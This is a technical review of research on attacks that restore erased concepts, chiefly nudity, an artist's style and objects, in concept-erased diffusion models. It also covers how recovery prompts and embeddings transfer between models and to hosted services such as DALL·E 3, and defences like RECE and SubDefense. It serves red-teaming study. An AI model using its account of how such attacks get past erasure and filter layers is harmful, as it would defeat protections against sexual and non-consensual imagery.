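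Meng and colleagues provide the best baselines because they tested the ordinary prompts and the Ring-A-Bell versions on the same models. Gains are in percentage points.

| Method | Nudity: no attack → Ring-A-Bell | Gain | Birds: no attack → Ring-A-Bell | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 45.0% → 71% | 26 | 80.5% → 93% | 12.5 |
| CA | 21.0% → 32% | 11 | 79.0% → 92% | 13 |
| Receler | 19.0% → 12% | −7 | 59.5% → 78% | 18.5 |
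| RECE | 2.0% → 3% | 1 | 55.0% → 72% | 17 |
| MACE | 5.0% → 11% | 6 | 3.5% → 30% | 26.5 |
| SLD-Max | 3.5% → 9% | 5.5 | 64.0% → 68% | 4 |
| SAFREE | 14.0% → 47% | 33 | 73.5% → 99% | 25.5 |

For nudity, ESD and RECE were 68 points apart under replay, but most of that difference was present without an attack, at 43 points. The gains for RECE, MACE and SLD-Max are small enough to be due to chance, while the gain for SAFREE is too large for that. SAFREE removes parts of the encoded prompt that resemble the concept, without changing the model's weights.

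The results for birds are different. MACE has the largest gain of any method in the table, and RECE still draws birds for 72% of replayed prompts. ESD already drew birds for four out of five ordinary prompts, so its smaller gain doesn't show that it is more resistant. A method's resistance to replayed nudity prompts is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on other concepts.

### Why RECE and MACE resist replayed nudity prompts

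After UCE's edit, RECE looks for a vector $c'$ that produces roughly the same keys and values in the edited model as the vector $c$ for "nudity" produced in the original:

$$\min_{c'}\;\sum_i\big\|W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\big\|^2+\lambda\|c'\|^2.$$

The sum covers the key and value matrices in every cross-attention layer. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$c'=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)c.$$

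Suppose the only matrix were a single number. The original weight is 2, so an input of 1 gives an output of 2. UCE's edit reduces the weight to 0.5, but an input of 4 still gives 2. With $\lambda=0$, the formula gives exactly this input as $c'$. RECE then erases $c'$ too, and repeats the process. In the real model, a single vector has to reproduce the original outputs of many matrices at once, so the match is only approximate.

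The $\lambda$ term keeps $c'$ small because erasing a large vector damaged unrelated images too much. For nudity, Gong and colleagues repeated the process until the vectors it found no longer produced nude images.

RECE's repeated rounds of erasure probably explain much of its advantage over UCE. Both methods change the same 2.23% of the U-Net's weights, so the difference can't come from the location or number of the edited weights. A linear edit also affects inputs that partly point in the direction of the erased vector. Ring-A-Bell strings have encodings close to the concept's direction, so several rounds of erasure should block more of them than one round.

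ESD-u, by contrast, leaves the key and value matrices unchanged, so a replayed string gives the U-Net the same keys and values as before erasure. The retrained layers then have to suppress the image those values would otherwise produce. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because UCE does edit these matrices and still had higher rates than ESD in two studies.

The reason for MACE's resistance is less clear. MACE combines a closed-form edit of the cross-attention matrices with low-rank adapters, which are small trained additions to the weights. None of these studies tests the two parts separately. The closed-form edit may help for the same reason as in RECE, but it didn't prevent the large gain for birds.

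MACE and RECE may also resist recovery partly because they erase too much. When Shi and colleagues erased ten dog breeds at once, MACE drew the remaining breeds correctly 1.5% of the time and RECE 19.5%, compared with 27.2% for ESD-u. A model that has largely lost the ability to draw dogs will resist prompts for any particular breed. Erasing single concepts did less damage. In tests by Meng and colleagues, a standard score for how well images match their prompts fell from 31.73 to 29.81 for RECE, 31.23 for MACE and 31.59 for ESD. General damage is therefore a more plausible explanation for RECE than for MACE.

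### RECE under direct attack

Replaying a fixed prompt set can show that erasure failed, but not that it succeeded. In one experiment, a model erased with RECE produced nudity for 3.33% of prompts without an attack and for 62.44% when researchers attacked it directly. Gong and colleagues found that replay and direct attack gave very different results on the same two models.

| Attack on nudity erasure, v1.4 | ESD-u | RECE |
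|---|---|---|
| Replayed Ring-A-Bell prompts | 69.72% (99 of 142) | 13.38% (19 of 142) |
| UnlearnDiffAtk on the target | 66.20% (94 of 142) | 65.49% (93 of 142) |
| P4D on the target | 63.38% (90 of 142) | 64.79% (92 of 142) |

ESD-u failed on 80 more prompts than RECE under replay, but only one more under UnlearnDiffAtk. RECE had mainly blocked the kind of prompt that Ring-A-Bell produces, so the replay results alone would greatly overstate how much more of the model's ability to draw nudity it had removed than ESD-u.

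The direct attacks had an advantage, because UnlearnDiffAtk gets up to 40 tries per prompt and a replayed prompt may get only one. Retrying could therefore explain some of RECE's 52-point difference between replay and UnlearnDiffAtk. Even so, the edited model must still be able to draw nudity in response to typed text.

Direct searches succeed against RECE perhaps because its own search considers only single vectors. UnlearnDiffAtk can find a string that spreads the concept over several tokens, or that describes a body without resembling the word "nudity". RECE does not search for such combinations, so it is not specifically designed to block them.

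CeFlune, the method Li and colleagues propose, is a more extreme case. None of the 480 replayed Ring-A-Bell prompts worked on it, but IVO, which optimises the starting noise, succeeded 43.54% of the time. IVO's rate is raised by generating 30 candidate images per prompt and counting a success if any of them shows the concept. Zero successes in 480 independent attempts would normally mean, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.6%. That limit applies only to prompts made in the same way, not to the results of a search on CeFlune itself.

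## Commercial image generators, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can also replay recovery prompts on a hosted service, which returns an image or a refusal but doesn't let outsiders inspect the model. *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested P4D-K prompts that had produced nudity on all four of its protected open models. The success rate was 56.14% on SDXL, 30.70% on Midjourney and 8.77% on DALL·E 3. The team last accessed Midjourney and DALL·E 3 in March 2024 and doesn't say which version of Midjourney it used.

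The paper doesn't state how many prompts the team used, but all three rates match whole numbers out of 114 (64, 35 and 10 successes), and no smaller total fits. The paper's other figures imply slightly more universal prompts (about 123 if the collection's stated size of 384 is right, or 121 without duplicates), so the team may have left out a few. With 114 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for DALL·E 3 is about 5% to 15%.

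These prompts were also the most transferable third of the P4D-K collection, and the paper gives no results for the rest. If none of the others worked on Midjourney, the success rate there for the whole collection would be about 9%. The paper also doesn't report rates without the attack, so the original words that P4D-K leaves in each prompt may alone explain the results.

### SDXL's public weights

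Chin and colleagues group SDXL with "closed-source" models, but its developer, Stability AI, has published the weights, so anyone can run it without a service's filters. SDXL is also an unerased model, so the 56.14% should be grouped with the earlier results for unerased Stable Diffusion v2.0 and v2.1. On unerased v1.4, P4D-K prompts from ESD had succeeded 84.92% of the time. One of SDXL's two text encoders is the CLIP encoder from v1.4, which may help some strings keep their effect, but the prompts' original wording could account for the whole 56.14%.

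In *PLA*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested SDXL v1.0 separately from online services. They added a prompt filter and a safety checker to each open model and used 100 nudity prompts from I2P. The table shows their results for three older attacks, averaged over three safety checkers.

| Attack | SD v1.5, any of four images | SDXL, any of four images | SDXL, one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 50.53% | 27.53% | 14.34% |
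| UnlearnDiffAtk | 73.27% | 64.98% | 38.90% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 77.76% | 73.30% | 45.24% |

Ring-A-Bell's success rate fell by almost half on SDXL, perhaps because it chooses tokens for their effect on a particular text encoder. But MMA-Diffusion also works through a text encoder, and its rate fell by only 4 points. UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts normally still contain the original request. The rates therefore depend on the added filters and how explicit the prompts remain, as well as any effect of the optimised tokens.

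### Later tests on hosted services

Lyu and colleagues tested online services with a smaller sample of 20 nudity prompts and 20 violence prompts. Six people judged the images, and an attack counted as successful if any of four images was unsafe.

| Attack | Stability.ai, nudity | DALL·E 3, nudity | Stability.ai, violence | DALL·E 3, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 31.27% | 26.97% | 46.24% | 51.31% |
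| UnlearnDiffAtk | 44.03% | 28.02% | 40.81% | 24.76% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 46.89% | 28.72% | 42.57% | 25.80% |

UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts are the closest to recovery prompts here, since the attack was built to search on erased models, but the main text doesn't specify which model the search used for this test. With 20 prompts, a rate near 30% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the three nudity results on DALL·E 3 are statistically indistinguishable. Six yes-or-no judgements on each of 20 prompts would give rates that are multiples of 1/120, but none of the rates in the table fits, possibly because the researchers averaged over repeated runs.

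UnlearnDiffAtk's 28.02% success rate on DALL·E 3 is about three times P4D's 8.77%, but the difference could come largely from the number of images generated per prompt. The P4D paper doesn't report this number for the commercial services. If it was one, and every prompt had the same 8.77% chance of success on each try, four tries would raise the rate to about 31%. If it was three, as on open models, a fourth try would raise the rate only to about 12%.

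Rates for newer attacks vary even more. *MacPrompt* (2026) reports 65% on DALL·E 3 and 96% on Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant. Its developers designed the method to get past safety filters, so these rates don't show how often a prompt from an erased model would work. Reported rates for DALL·E 3 now range from 9% to 65%, in tests with different prompts, dates and scoring rules.

*GenBreak* (2025) has a clearer sampling rule. It trained a language model to write prompts against open models with content filters, and evaluated the prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. It then tried 100 randomly chosen prompts per method and type of harmful content on commercial services, with only one attempt each, so retries could not raise the success rate. It reports strong transfer. But the experiment measures transfer between filtered systems, because the open models had not undergone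 concept erasure.

### The layers of a hosted service

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes several protections around the image generator, the first of which is filtering the training data. OpenAI had removed violent and sexual images from the training data for DALL·E 2, as its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains. For DALL·E 3, it loosened these broad filters, partly because they had removed a disproportionate number of images of women, and added narrower filters for the most explicit material.

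ChatGPT may refuse a request for an image, and text classifiers and blocklists also screen it. If the request passes, ChatGPT rewrites it as a more detailed prompt, removing the names of public figures among other things, and DALL·E 3 generates an image from that prompt. An image classifier then checks the image before the user sees it.

DALL·E 3 also had a safeguard that resembled guidance-based erasure. When the image classifier flagged an image as sexually suggestive, the system could send the prompt back to the generator and use the classifier to steer the new image away from suggestive content. Unlike SLD, this safeguard ran only after the classifier had flagged an image. OpenAI introduced it mainly for innocent requests that unexpectedly produced suggestive images.

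These layers can stop a recovery prompt in ways that look alike from outside.

| Layer | What happens inside the service | What the user may see |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The generator never learned much of the concept | A harmless image |
| Prompt screening | The request never reaches the generator | A refusal |
| Prompt rewriting | The generator receives different text | A harmless image |
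| Erasure or guidance | The generator suppresses the concept | A harmless image |
| Output classifier | The service discards the finished image | A refusal |

Other providers combine similar safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists dataset filtering, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and safety filtering in the product. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes removing pornographic and violent material from training data. Neither document mentions concept erasure, but "fine-tuning" could include training that suppresses a concept.

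According to *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs fine-tunes its FLUX.2 models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, especially those needed for sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. This is close to fine-tuning erasure, although the post doesn't give the training objective. The company's hosted services add separate filters.

Whether a service "uses concept erasure" also depends on the definition. Kim and Qi present erasure as an alternative to external filtering, but their list of methods includes one that rewrites prompts and another that detects adversarial ones. By that broad definition, DALL·E 3 certainly used erasure. But a prompt that gets past a rewriter is little evidence about the U-Net changes made by ESD or UCE.

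### What a success or failure can show

A prompt that describes nudity will work on Midjourney if the generator can draw nudity and the filters miss the request, so a success there can be explained without erasure. Chin and colleagues take the 30.70% as evidence that their prompts apply across different architectures. That may be true, but the result doesn't show that Midjourney shares a flaw with ESD or SLD, because it isn't known whether Midjourney's developers had erased anything.

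Failures are just as ambiguous. Suppose a share $p$ of prompts passes the input checks, the generator draws the concept for a share $g$ of those, and the output classifier catches a share $d$ of the resulting images. The success rate is then

$$\text{ASR}=p\,g\,(1-d).$$

Two services can have the same ASR even if only one has a generator that rarely draws the concept. A service with no filters whose generator draws the concept for 9% of prompts has an ASR of 9%. A service that blocks half the prompts, draws the concept for 90% of the rest, and catches 80% of those images also has an ASR of 9%, since $0.5\times0.9\times0.2=0.09$.

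OpenAI's tests of DALL·E 3 show how much the last layer, an image classifier, can change a prompt's success rate. The first classifier caught 1 of 64 difficult images, many of which had only a small offensive area. After OpenAI retrained the classifier and changed how it cropped the images, it caught 50. A prompt that always produced images like these would have succeeded about 98% of the time with the first classifier and 22% with the last, using the same generator.

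Chin and colleagues report that DALL·E 3 refused some of their prompts and produced no nudity for most of the others, and they describe this as effectively erasing the concept. The harmless images could have resulted from ChatGPT rewriting the prompts. If so, DALL·E 3 never received the recovery prompts, and the test didn't measure transfer to the generator. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that rewriting makes transfer to DALL·E 3 harder, though it shows two successful examples.

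According to OpenAI, an early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nude or sexual content, which is some direct evidence that the concept was not missing from the generator. The launch version had more safeguards, and OpenAI notes that these sometimes differed between its API and ChatGPT. A single rate for "DALL·E 3" therefore describes one way of accessing the service at one time.

### Retired versions and current ones

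In March 2025, OpenAI introduced a new image generator built into GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes it as autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece instead of removing noise from a whole latent as DALL·E did. ESD and SLD work by changing noise predictions, so neither applies to such a generator without modification. A recovery prompt's success on DALL·E 3 is weak evidence about how it would perform on this kind of system.

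Versions also change quickly. OpenAI published a *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and another for version 2.5 in September. By late November, its *Deployment safety* page listed a card for version 2.6. Filters may carry over more than generators do, since OpenAI describes the protections in 2.0 and 2.5 as building on those of the previous version. But OpenAI also retrains the filters, so an old success rate can go out of date even when the list of layers stays the same.

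Other kinds of attack still transfer between current services. In *TYPO* (2026), inputs developed against GPT-Image-2 succeeded more than 70% of the time on each of the other services tested. None of the tests described here gives a comparable success rate for recovery prompts from erased models on a service that was current in late 2026.

### What a provider can measure

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives results for challenging prompts that the company wrote to produce prohibited images. The figures for sexual content are consistent with whole-number counts out of 193 prompts.

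| Version | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 10.4% (20) | 87.6% (169) | 2.07% (4) |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 14.5% (28) | 84.5% (163) | 1.04% (2) |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst | 10.4% (20) | 89.1% (172) | 0.52% (1) |

Blocking provides most of the protection here. An outsider who counted only unsafe images would find a rate near zero and might conclude that the model couldn't draw them. The fall from four unsafe images to one could be due to chance, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the share of unsafe images shown.

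Even these results don't measure the generator alone, because the "blocked" column combines requests that OpenAI's system stopped before generation with images that it stopped afterwards. If most of the 172 blocked requests never reached the generator, they provide no evidence of what it would have produced.

OpenAI could find out by running the same prompts with the filters off. To test transfer, it would also need to run the original prompts without the recovery tokens the same number of times, and check whether the rewriting step had changed the text. Outsiders can run the original prompts too, but they usually can't turn off individual layers or return to an older version.

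Measuring the effect of erasure also requires comparing versions of the generator from before and after the training that suppresses the concept. Black Forest Labs commissioned a similar comparison from an outside company, Cinder, which tested early, intermediate and final versions of FLUX.2 as part of an evaluation with nearly 4,000 prompts. Human reviewers labelled the images. The fine-tuning reduced successful attacks by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions.

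The attacks included direct requests and several kinds of indirect wording, but the post doesn't mention recovery prompts from erased models. Because the weights of several FLUX.2 models are public, outside researchers could test such prompts on the generator alone. If a hosted service uses the same weights, repeating the test there would show how much protection its filters add.

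## Recovery embeddings shared by several erased models, 2025 and 2026

Users can't enter recovery embeddings into a service that accepts only text, but anyone who downloads an erased model can load one into it. In *The Dual Power of Interpretable Token Embeddings*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced SubAttack, an attack that learns several embeddings for each concept and builds them from the model's own vocabulary. Embeddings learned on one erased model restored nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches on others. The paper first appeared in April 2025, and its October 2026 revision includes a test of how closely repeated searches agree.

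### Embeddings built from vocabulary words

SubAttack uses the same loss as textual inversion, with 100 pictures of the concept from Stable Diffusion v1.4, but it doesn't let the vector take just any value. If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ in the vocabulary, the first recovery embedding must have the form

$$v_1=\sum_i\alpha_i e_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0.$$

The search trains a small neural network to compute each weight $\alpha_i$ from $e_i$. Since no weight is negative, researchers can rank the tokens by weight to see which tokens make up the embedding.

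Before learning another embedding, SubAttack removes the direction of $v_1$ from every token:

$$e_i'=e_i-\frac{v_1^{\top}e_i}{\|v_1\|^2}\,v_1.$$

If $v_1$ is $(1,0)$ and a token's embedding is $(3,4)$, the embedding becomes $(0,4)$. No mix of the altered embeddings has a component along $v_1$, so the next embedding is orthogonal to it. Repeating the process gives mutually orthogonal embeddings that span a subspace. The standard attack uses five, each of which replaces the concept's name in the prompt.

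Strictly speaking, only $v_1$ is a non-negative mix of the real vocabulary. The altered tokens already have a multiple of $v_1$ subtracted, so later embeddings can include real words with negative weights.

### What the mixes contain

To find recurring words, Chen and colleagues learned 100 embeddings per model and counted the 50 highest-weighted tokens in each. For churches, the common words on ESD and UCE were religious names and places, such as "mary" and "abbey", along with "kirk", a Scots word for a church. On FMN and SPM, "church" itself was prominent. This fits how often the models still drew churches without an attack, which was for 52% of ordinary prompts on FMN and 44% on SPM, compared with 9% on ESD and 7% on UCE. The researchers conclude that erasure weakens the explicit link between a concept and its name but leaves indirect associations in place. Van Gogh is a partial exception,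 because parts of his name appeared in the mixes for all four models.

By default, SubAttack uses only the 5,000 tokens most similar to the target concept, so words related to churches were bound to dominate. This restriction also raised the attack's success rate for nudity on ESD from 28.33% with the full vocabulary to 97.56%. The differences between models are more informative than the words themselves, since the token selection alone doesn't explain why "church" is prominent on FMN but not on ESD.

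The mixes also combine far more than a few words. It takes 547 tokens to account for 90% of the squared weight of the first church embedding for ESD, and 1,455 for the first nudity embedding. A prompt has room for 77 tokens, so nobody could type out such a mix, and the top words are a small part of it.

Garbage trucks were harder to restore this way. SubAttack raised the white-box rate from 4% to 31% on ESD and from 11% to 44% on UCE, but from 13% to 78% on SPM. The five mixes evidently missed much of what the ESD model could still draw. Kolton and colleagues restored garbage trucks on ESD 82% of the time with typed prompts, although they used different test prompts and several attempts for each.

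### Transfer from ESD

The main transfer test took inputs found by attacking ESD and tried them on FMN, UCE and SPM. It compared SubAttack's five embeddings with UnlearnDiffAtk's typed prompts and with the attack from Pham and colleagues, which learns one embedding that isn't restricted to the vocabulary. Each concept had 900 pairs of a prompt and a random seed, all of which produced the concept on the original model. Transfer gains are in brackets, in percentage points.

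| Concept and target | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Unrestricted embedding | SubAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, FMN | 90.00% | 93.33% (+3) | 93.00% (+3) | 96.89% (+7) |
| Nudity, UCE | 23.00% | 41.33% (+18) | 18.33% (−5) | 77.00% (+54) |
| Nudity, SPM | 22.56% | 38.22% (+16) | 37.56% (+15) | 80.44% (+58) |
| Van Gogh, FMN | 21.56% | 12.78% (−9) | 72.33% (+51) | 72.67% (+51) |
| Van Gogh, UCE | 71.44% | 64.00% (−7) | 43.56% (−28) | 88.89% (+17) |
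| Van Gogh, SPM | 43.78% | 47.11% (+3) | 81.33% (+38) | 86.89% (+43) |
| Church, FMN | 51.56% | 6.19% (−45) | 91.00% (+39) | 92.89% (+41) |
| Church, UCE | 6.55% | 13.33% (+7) | 70.11% (+64) | 83.77% (+77) |
| Church, SPM | 43.78% | 58.00% (+14) | 92.78% (+49) | 92.00% (+48) |

The raw attack success rates for nudity are misleading because an erased model may still draw nudity without an attack. FMN did so for 90% of the prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk raised this to 93.33%, a gain of about 3 points, while SubAttack's 77% on UCE was a gain of 54 points.

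Five of the 27 gains are negative. For UnlearnDiffAtk, the added string probably spoiled some prompts that already worked on the target. The loss of 45 points for churches on FMN is suspiciously large, though, and is weak evidence about typed prompts in general. Even UnlearnDiffAtk's white-box rate on that model was 35.33%, below the no-attack rate of 51.56%, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 96% for the same kind of model. The 6.19% also doesn't match a whole number of successes out of 900, so the test may have used fewer prompts.

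A negative gain means something different for an embedding, because the embedding replaces the words "Van Gogh" in the prompt. The model erased with UCE produced the style for 71% of prompts with his name and 44% with the unrestricted embedding, a gain of −28 points. Yet the embedding may have supplied the style in all of the 44%. Deleting the name without replacing it would give a better baseline, because it would show how often the rest of the prompt was enough to produce the style.

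### Five tries against one

Chen and colleagues counted SubAttack as successful if any of its five embeddings produced the concept, but they tried each transferred input from the other two attacks only once. This difference could account for much of SubAttack's lead.

If every nudity prompt had the same 23% chance of working on UCE at each attempt, five attempts with the ordinary prompt would succeed 73% of the time, close to SubAttack's 77%. The same calculation for churches on UCE gives 29%, compared with SubAttack's 84%. On these assumptions, retrying could explain nearly all of the nudity result but not the church result.

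In practice, retries help less than this, because some prompts are much harder than others. The October 2026 revision reports a white-box test on ESD in which the first embedding succeeded 61.7% of the time on average and the first five together succeeded 78.0%. Five independent tries at 61.7% would reach 99%. If the extra tries also added about 16 points on UCE, the gain for nudity there would still be close to 40 points. Extra tries could add more on a target where each embedding works less often.

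The unrestricted embedding provides cleaner evidence that embeddings transfer, because it was given only one try. It gained 64 points for churches on UCE and between 38 and 51 points in four other tests. SubAttack's advantage over it is less consistent. SubAttack led by more than 40 points in three tests, two of them for nudity, but the two were within 2 points for churches on FMN and SPM and for Van Gogh on FMN. On UCE, the unrestricted nudity embedding did no better than the ordinary prompts, and Han and colleagues also found almost no transfer for this combination.

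SubAttack's transfer results can be compared directly with its white-box results because both allow five tries. Embeddings learned on ESD did 4 to 7 points better on SPM than embeddings learned on SPM itself, for all three concepts. On UCE, they were within 10 points of the white-box rates. An attacker without access to SPM or UCE would therefore have lost little or nothing by searching on ESD instead.

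### Other source models and the original

The paper also gives transfer results for four other pairs of models. They again allow five tries.

| Source → target | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN → UCE | 72.00% (+49) | 91.11% (+20) | 79.33% (+73) |
| SPM → UCE | 86.11% (+63) | 80.55% (+9) | 68.33% (+62) |
| UCE → ESD | 81.33% (+63) | 48.55% (+43) | 42.44% (+33) |
| UCE → FMN | 93.44% (+3) | 62.55% (+41) | 78.77% (+27) |

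All the gains are positive, and the smallest are for targets that already drew the concept most of the time. Transfer works in both directions between closed-form and fine-tuning erasure, but not equally well. For churches, embeddings from ESD gained 77 points on UCE, about as much as a search on UCE itself. Embeddings from UCE gained 33 points on ESD, compared with 82 for a search on ESD itself. The tests include no guidance-based model.

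The rates from FMN to UCE are much higher than in Han and colleagues' matrix, where FMN's embeddings almost never restored nudity or Van Gogh's style on UCE. SubAttack's extra tries and its restriction to related words may both have raised the rates. But this UCE model was also easier to attack, since it still produced nudity for 23% of ordinary prompts and Van Gogh's style for 71%, while Han and colleagues' UCE model produced neither.

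Chen and colleagues also tried the embeddings from all four erased models on the original Stable Diffusion v1.4. The embeddings produced the concept between 84% and 98% of the time.

| Source | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 97.44% | 86.00% | 87.22% |
| FMN | 97.78% | 84.00% | 92.56% |
| UCE | 95.89% | 88.44% | 85.56% |
| SPM | 86.11% | 93.11% | 84.33% |

These success rates supplement the few sample images that Pham and colleagues published in 2023. The transfer gains are technically negative because the researchers chose prompts that always worked on the original model. Chen and colleagues take the high rates as evidence that the embeddings are inherited from the original model. The embeddings could instead have rebuilt the concept from other features, as could those behind the earlier images.

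### Why one attack scored 41% and 0.7%

UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts from ESD produced nudity on UCE 41.33% of the time in this study, but 0.7% of the time in the comparison by Han and colleagues. The two teams' results on UCE were already very different before any transfer.

| Nudity on UCE | Chen and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 23.00% | 0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk prompts from ESD | 41.33% | 0.7% |
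| UnlearnDiffAtk, white-box | 78.22% | 1.4% |

If the white-box search almost never works, transferred prompts are unlikely to work either. The 0.7% and 1.4% rates probably correspond to one and two images out of 141, which is too few to show whether prompts transfer.

The choice of prompts doesn't explain the gap. Chen and colleagues used new prompts that name the concept in their main tests, but they also attacked the same UCE model with I2P prompts. With these, the no-attack rate was 22% and UnlearnDiffAtk's white-box rate was 79%, almost the same as before.

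Scoring probably explains some of the difference. Han and colleagues counted five types of exposed body part and required a NudeNet confidence of at least 0.6. A stricter rule would lower the rates on every model, and their rates were also lower on ESD and FMN. But FMN still produced nudity for 56% of their ordinary prompts, so strict scoring alone is unlikely to have reduced UCE's rate from about 22% to zero. They probably also had a more thoroughly erased UCE model and a weaker search, as their other white-box results suggest.

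The 41.33% is therefore the more useful figure for transfer, but it applies only to a UCE model with incomplete erasure. It represents a gain of 18 points, about a third of the 55 points that the white-box search added.

### Embeddings learned on the unerased model

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested whether embeddings learned on the original model transfer to erased ones. They used textual inversion on Stable Diffusion v1.4 to learn an embedding from each reference picture, then put it in prompts for models erased with ESD, UCE and Receler. The concepts were ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They checked the results with GroundingDINO, an object detector.

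| Target | Ordinary prompt | Embedding from the original model | Same, with noise added to the pictures | White-box embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 91.1% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 35.7% | 54.2% | 90.4% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 12.4% | Slightly higher | 56.0% |

Without the added noise, the transfer gains were 15 points on ESD, 17 on UCE and −3 on Receler, far below the white-box gains of 65, 72 and 41 points. Typed prompts from Ring-A-Bell did better than these embeddings on ESD, at 66.7%, and about as well on UCE, at 36.9%.

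Transfer therefore seems much easier from an erased model to the original than the other way round. This fits Han and colleagues' results, in which embeddings from the original model mostly failed unless the search included an erasure step.

Adding random noise to the reference pictures before the search raised the success rate by 33 points on ESD and 19 on UCE. Weng and colleagues suggest that the noise shifts the embedding's meaning, making it harder to suppress. If so, an attacker can get much of the benefit of searching on an erased model without access to one. The noise helped little against Receler, which its developers had trained against adversarial prompts.

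### Blocking the subspace

SubAttack's embeddings also provide a defence, called SubDefense. If the columns of $V$ are the embeddings found by the attack, the defence changes every token embedding to

$$e_i^{\text{new}}=e_i-V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}e_i.$$

The projection removes the part of each token embedding that lies in the subspace. Stable Diffusion's token embeddings have 768 dimensions, so blocking 100 orthogonal directions leaves 668. When an attack supplies its own embedding, the defence applies the same projection to it before the model uses it.

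Chen and colleagues reran the attacks after adding the defence, so each attack could search for inputs that still worked. The table gives their results for nudity on ESD with 100 directions blocked.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.11% | 0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 51.11% | 4.56% |
| SubAttack | 97.56% | 42.33% |
| Unrestricted embedding | 85.11% | 75.67% |

The unrestricted embedding lost less than 10 points when 100 directions were blocked, as it could still use the remaining 668 dimensions. Reducing its rate to 18% required blocking 350 directions, which seriously damaged ordinary images. A standard score for how well images match their prompts fell from 30.13 to 24.72, compared with 29.58 when 100 directions were blocked.

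The large drop for UnlearnDiffAtk depends on the prompts. On I2P prompts, its success rate fell only from 74% to 41% on ESD and remained between 45% and 59% on the other three models. The prompts in the main test mention nudity explicitly, so the projection can remove most of their meaning by altering a few words. I2P prompts often imply nudity through other words, which the projection may leave largely unchanged.

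SubDefense, with 20 directions blocked, also protected UCE better than RECE did. SubAttack's success rate for churches was 5% under SubDefense and 80% under RECE. But SubDefense was built to block the embeddings that SubAttack finds, so UnlearnDiffAtk is a fairer test. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rates were lower under SubDefense than under RECE, by 3 percentage points for nudity, 9 for Van Gogh and 11 for churches. For nudity, it still succeeded 74% of the time under SubDefense, compared with 78% on UCE with no extra defence.

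Someone with the model's weights wouldn't need any of these attacks, because they could undo SubDefense by loading the original token embeddings, which are public. The defence is more useful to a developer who controls how people run the model.

### How stable the subspace is

If erasure leaves a definite part of a concept behind, separate searches should find roughly the same subspace. Chen and colleagues tested this for nudity on ESD. They split their 100 pictures in half in three ways and ran three searches on each half, which gave 18 subspaces of 100 dimensions each.

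For two subspaces with orthonormal bases $U$ and $W$, they measured the overlap

$$\frac{\|U^{\top}W\|_F^2}{100}.$$

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. If 31 of the 100 directions coincided and the rest were orthogonal, it would be 0.31. Two random subspaces of this size have an expected overlap of $100/768$, or about 0.13.

The average overlap was 0.312 for searches that used different pictures and 0.320 for searches that used the same pictures with a different random start, so the choice of pictures made almost no difference. The overlap is well above chance, but most of each subspace differs from the others. The researchers therefore describe a reproducible residue and don't claim to have found a unique or complete representation of the concept.

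Random subspaces are also too weak a baseline. All 18 searches started from tokens chosen for their similarity to the same concept, and token embeddings don't spread evenly in all directions, so even random mixes of those tokens would probably overlap by more than 0.13. Measuring that overlap would show how much of the 0.31 comes from the search rather than the vocabulary.

The test also used only one erased model, ESD, so it shows that searches on ESD partly agree with one another, but not that ESD and UCE share a subspace. Researchers could test for a shared subspace by measuring the overlap between subspaces learned on the two models, or by checking whether a subspace learned on ESD protects UCE.

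### ReLAPSe's claim of transfer

ReLAPSe, which Kolton and colleagues released in February 2026, trains a language model to write recovery prompts. These prompts are ordinary text, so evidence that they transfer would matter more for hosted services than the embedding results do. The paper lists "transferability across unlearned models" among its contributions, but its experiments don't test it.

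The reward shows why. For a prompt $y$, it is the average reduction in the noise-prediction error compared with an empty prompt:

$$R(y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_{t_k},\varnothing)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_{t_k},y)\|^2\Big).$$

Here $x_{t_k}$ is a picture of the erased concept with noise added, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction of the erased model under attack. The language model writes eight prompts at a time, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Every training step therefore uses the target model. The paper's results are all white-box rates, and none come from moving prompts or a trained language model from one erased model to another.

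The paper's other transfer claims are about different prompts for the same erased model. One version of ReLAPSe trains separately for each picture, while the other trains a single language model on the whole set. The table compares the two versions on nudity.

| Target | No attack | Trained on the whole set | Trained for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.42% | 95.77% | 100% |
| FMN | 88.03% | 90.85% | 100% |
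| UCE | 21.83% | 50.00% | 98.59% |
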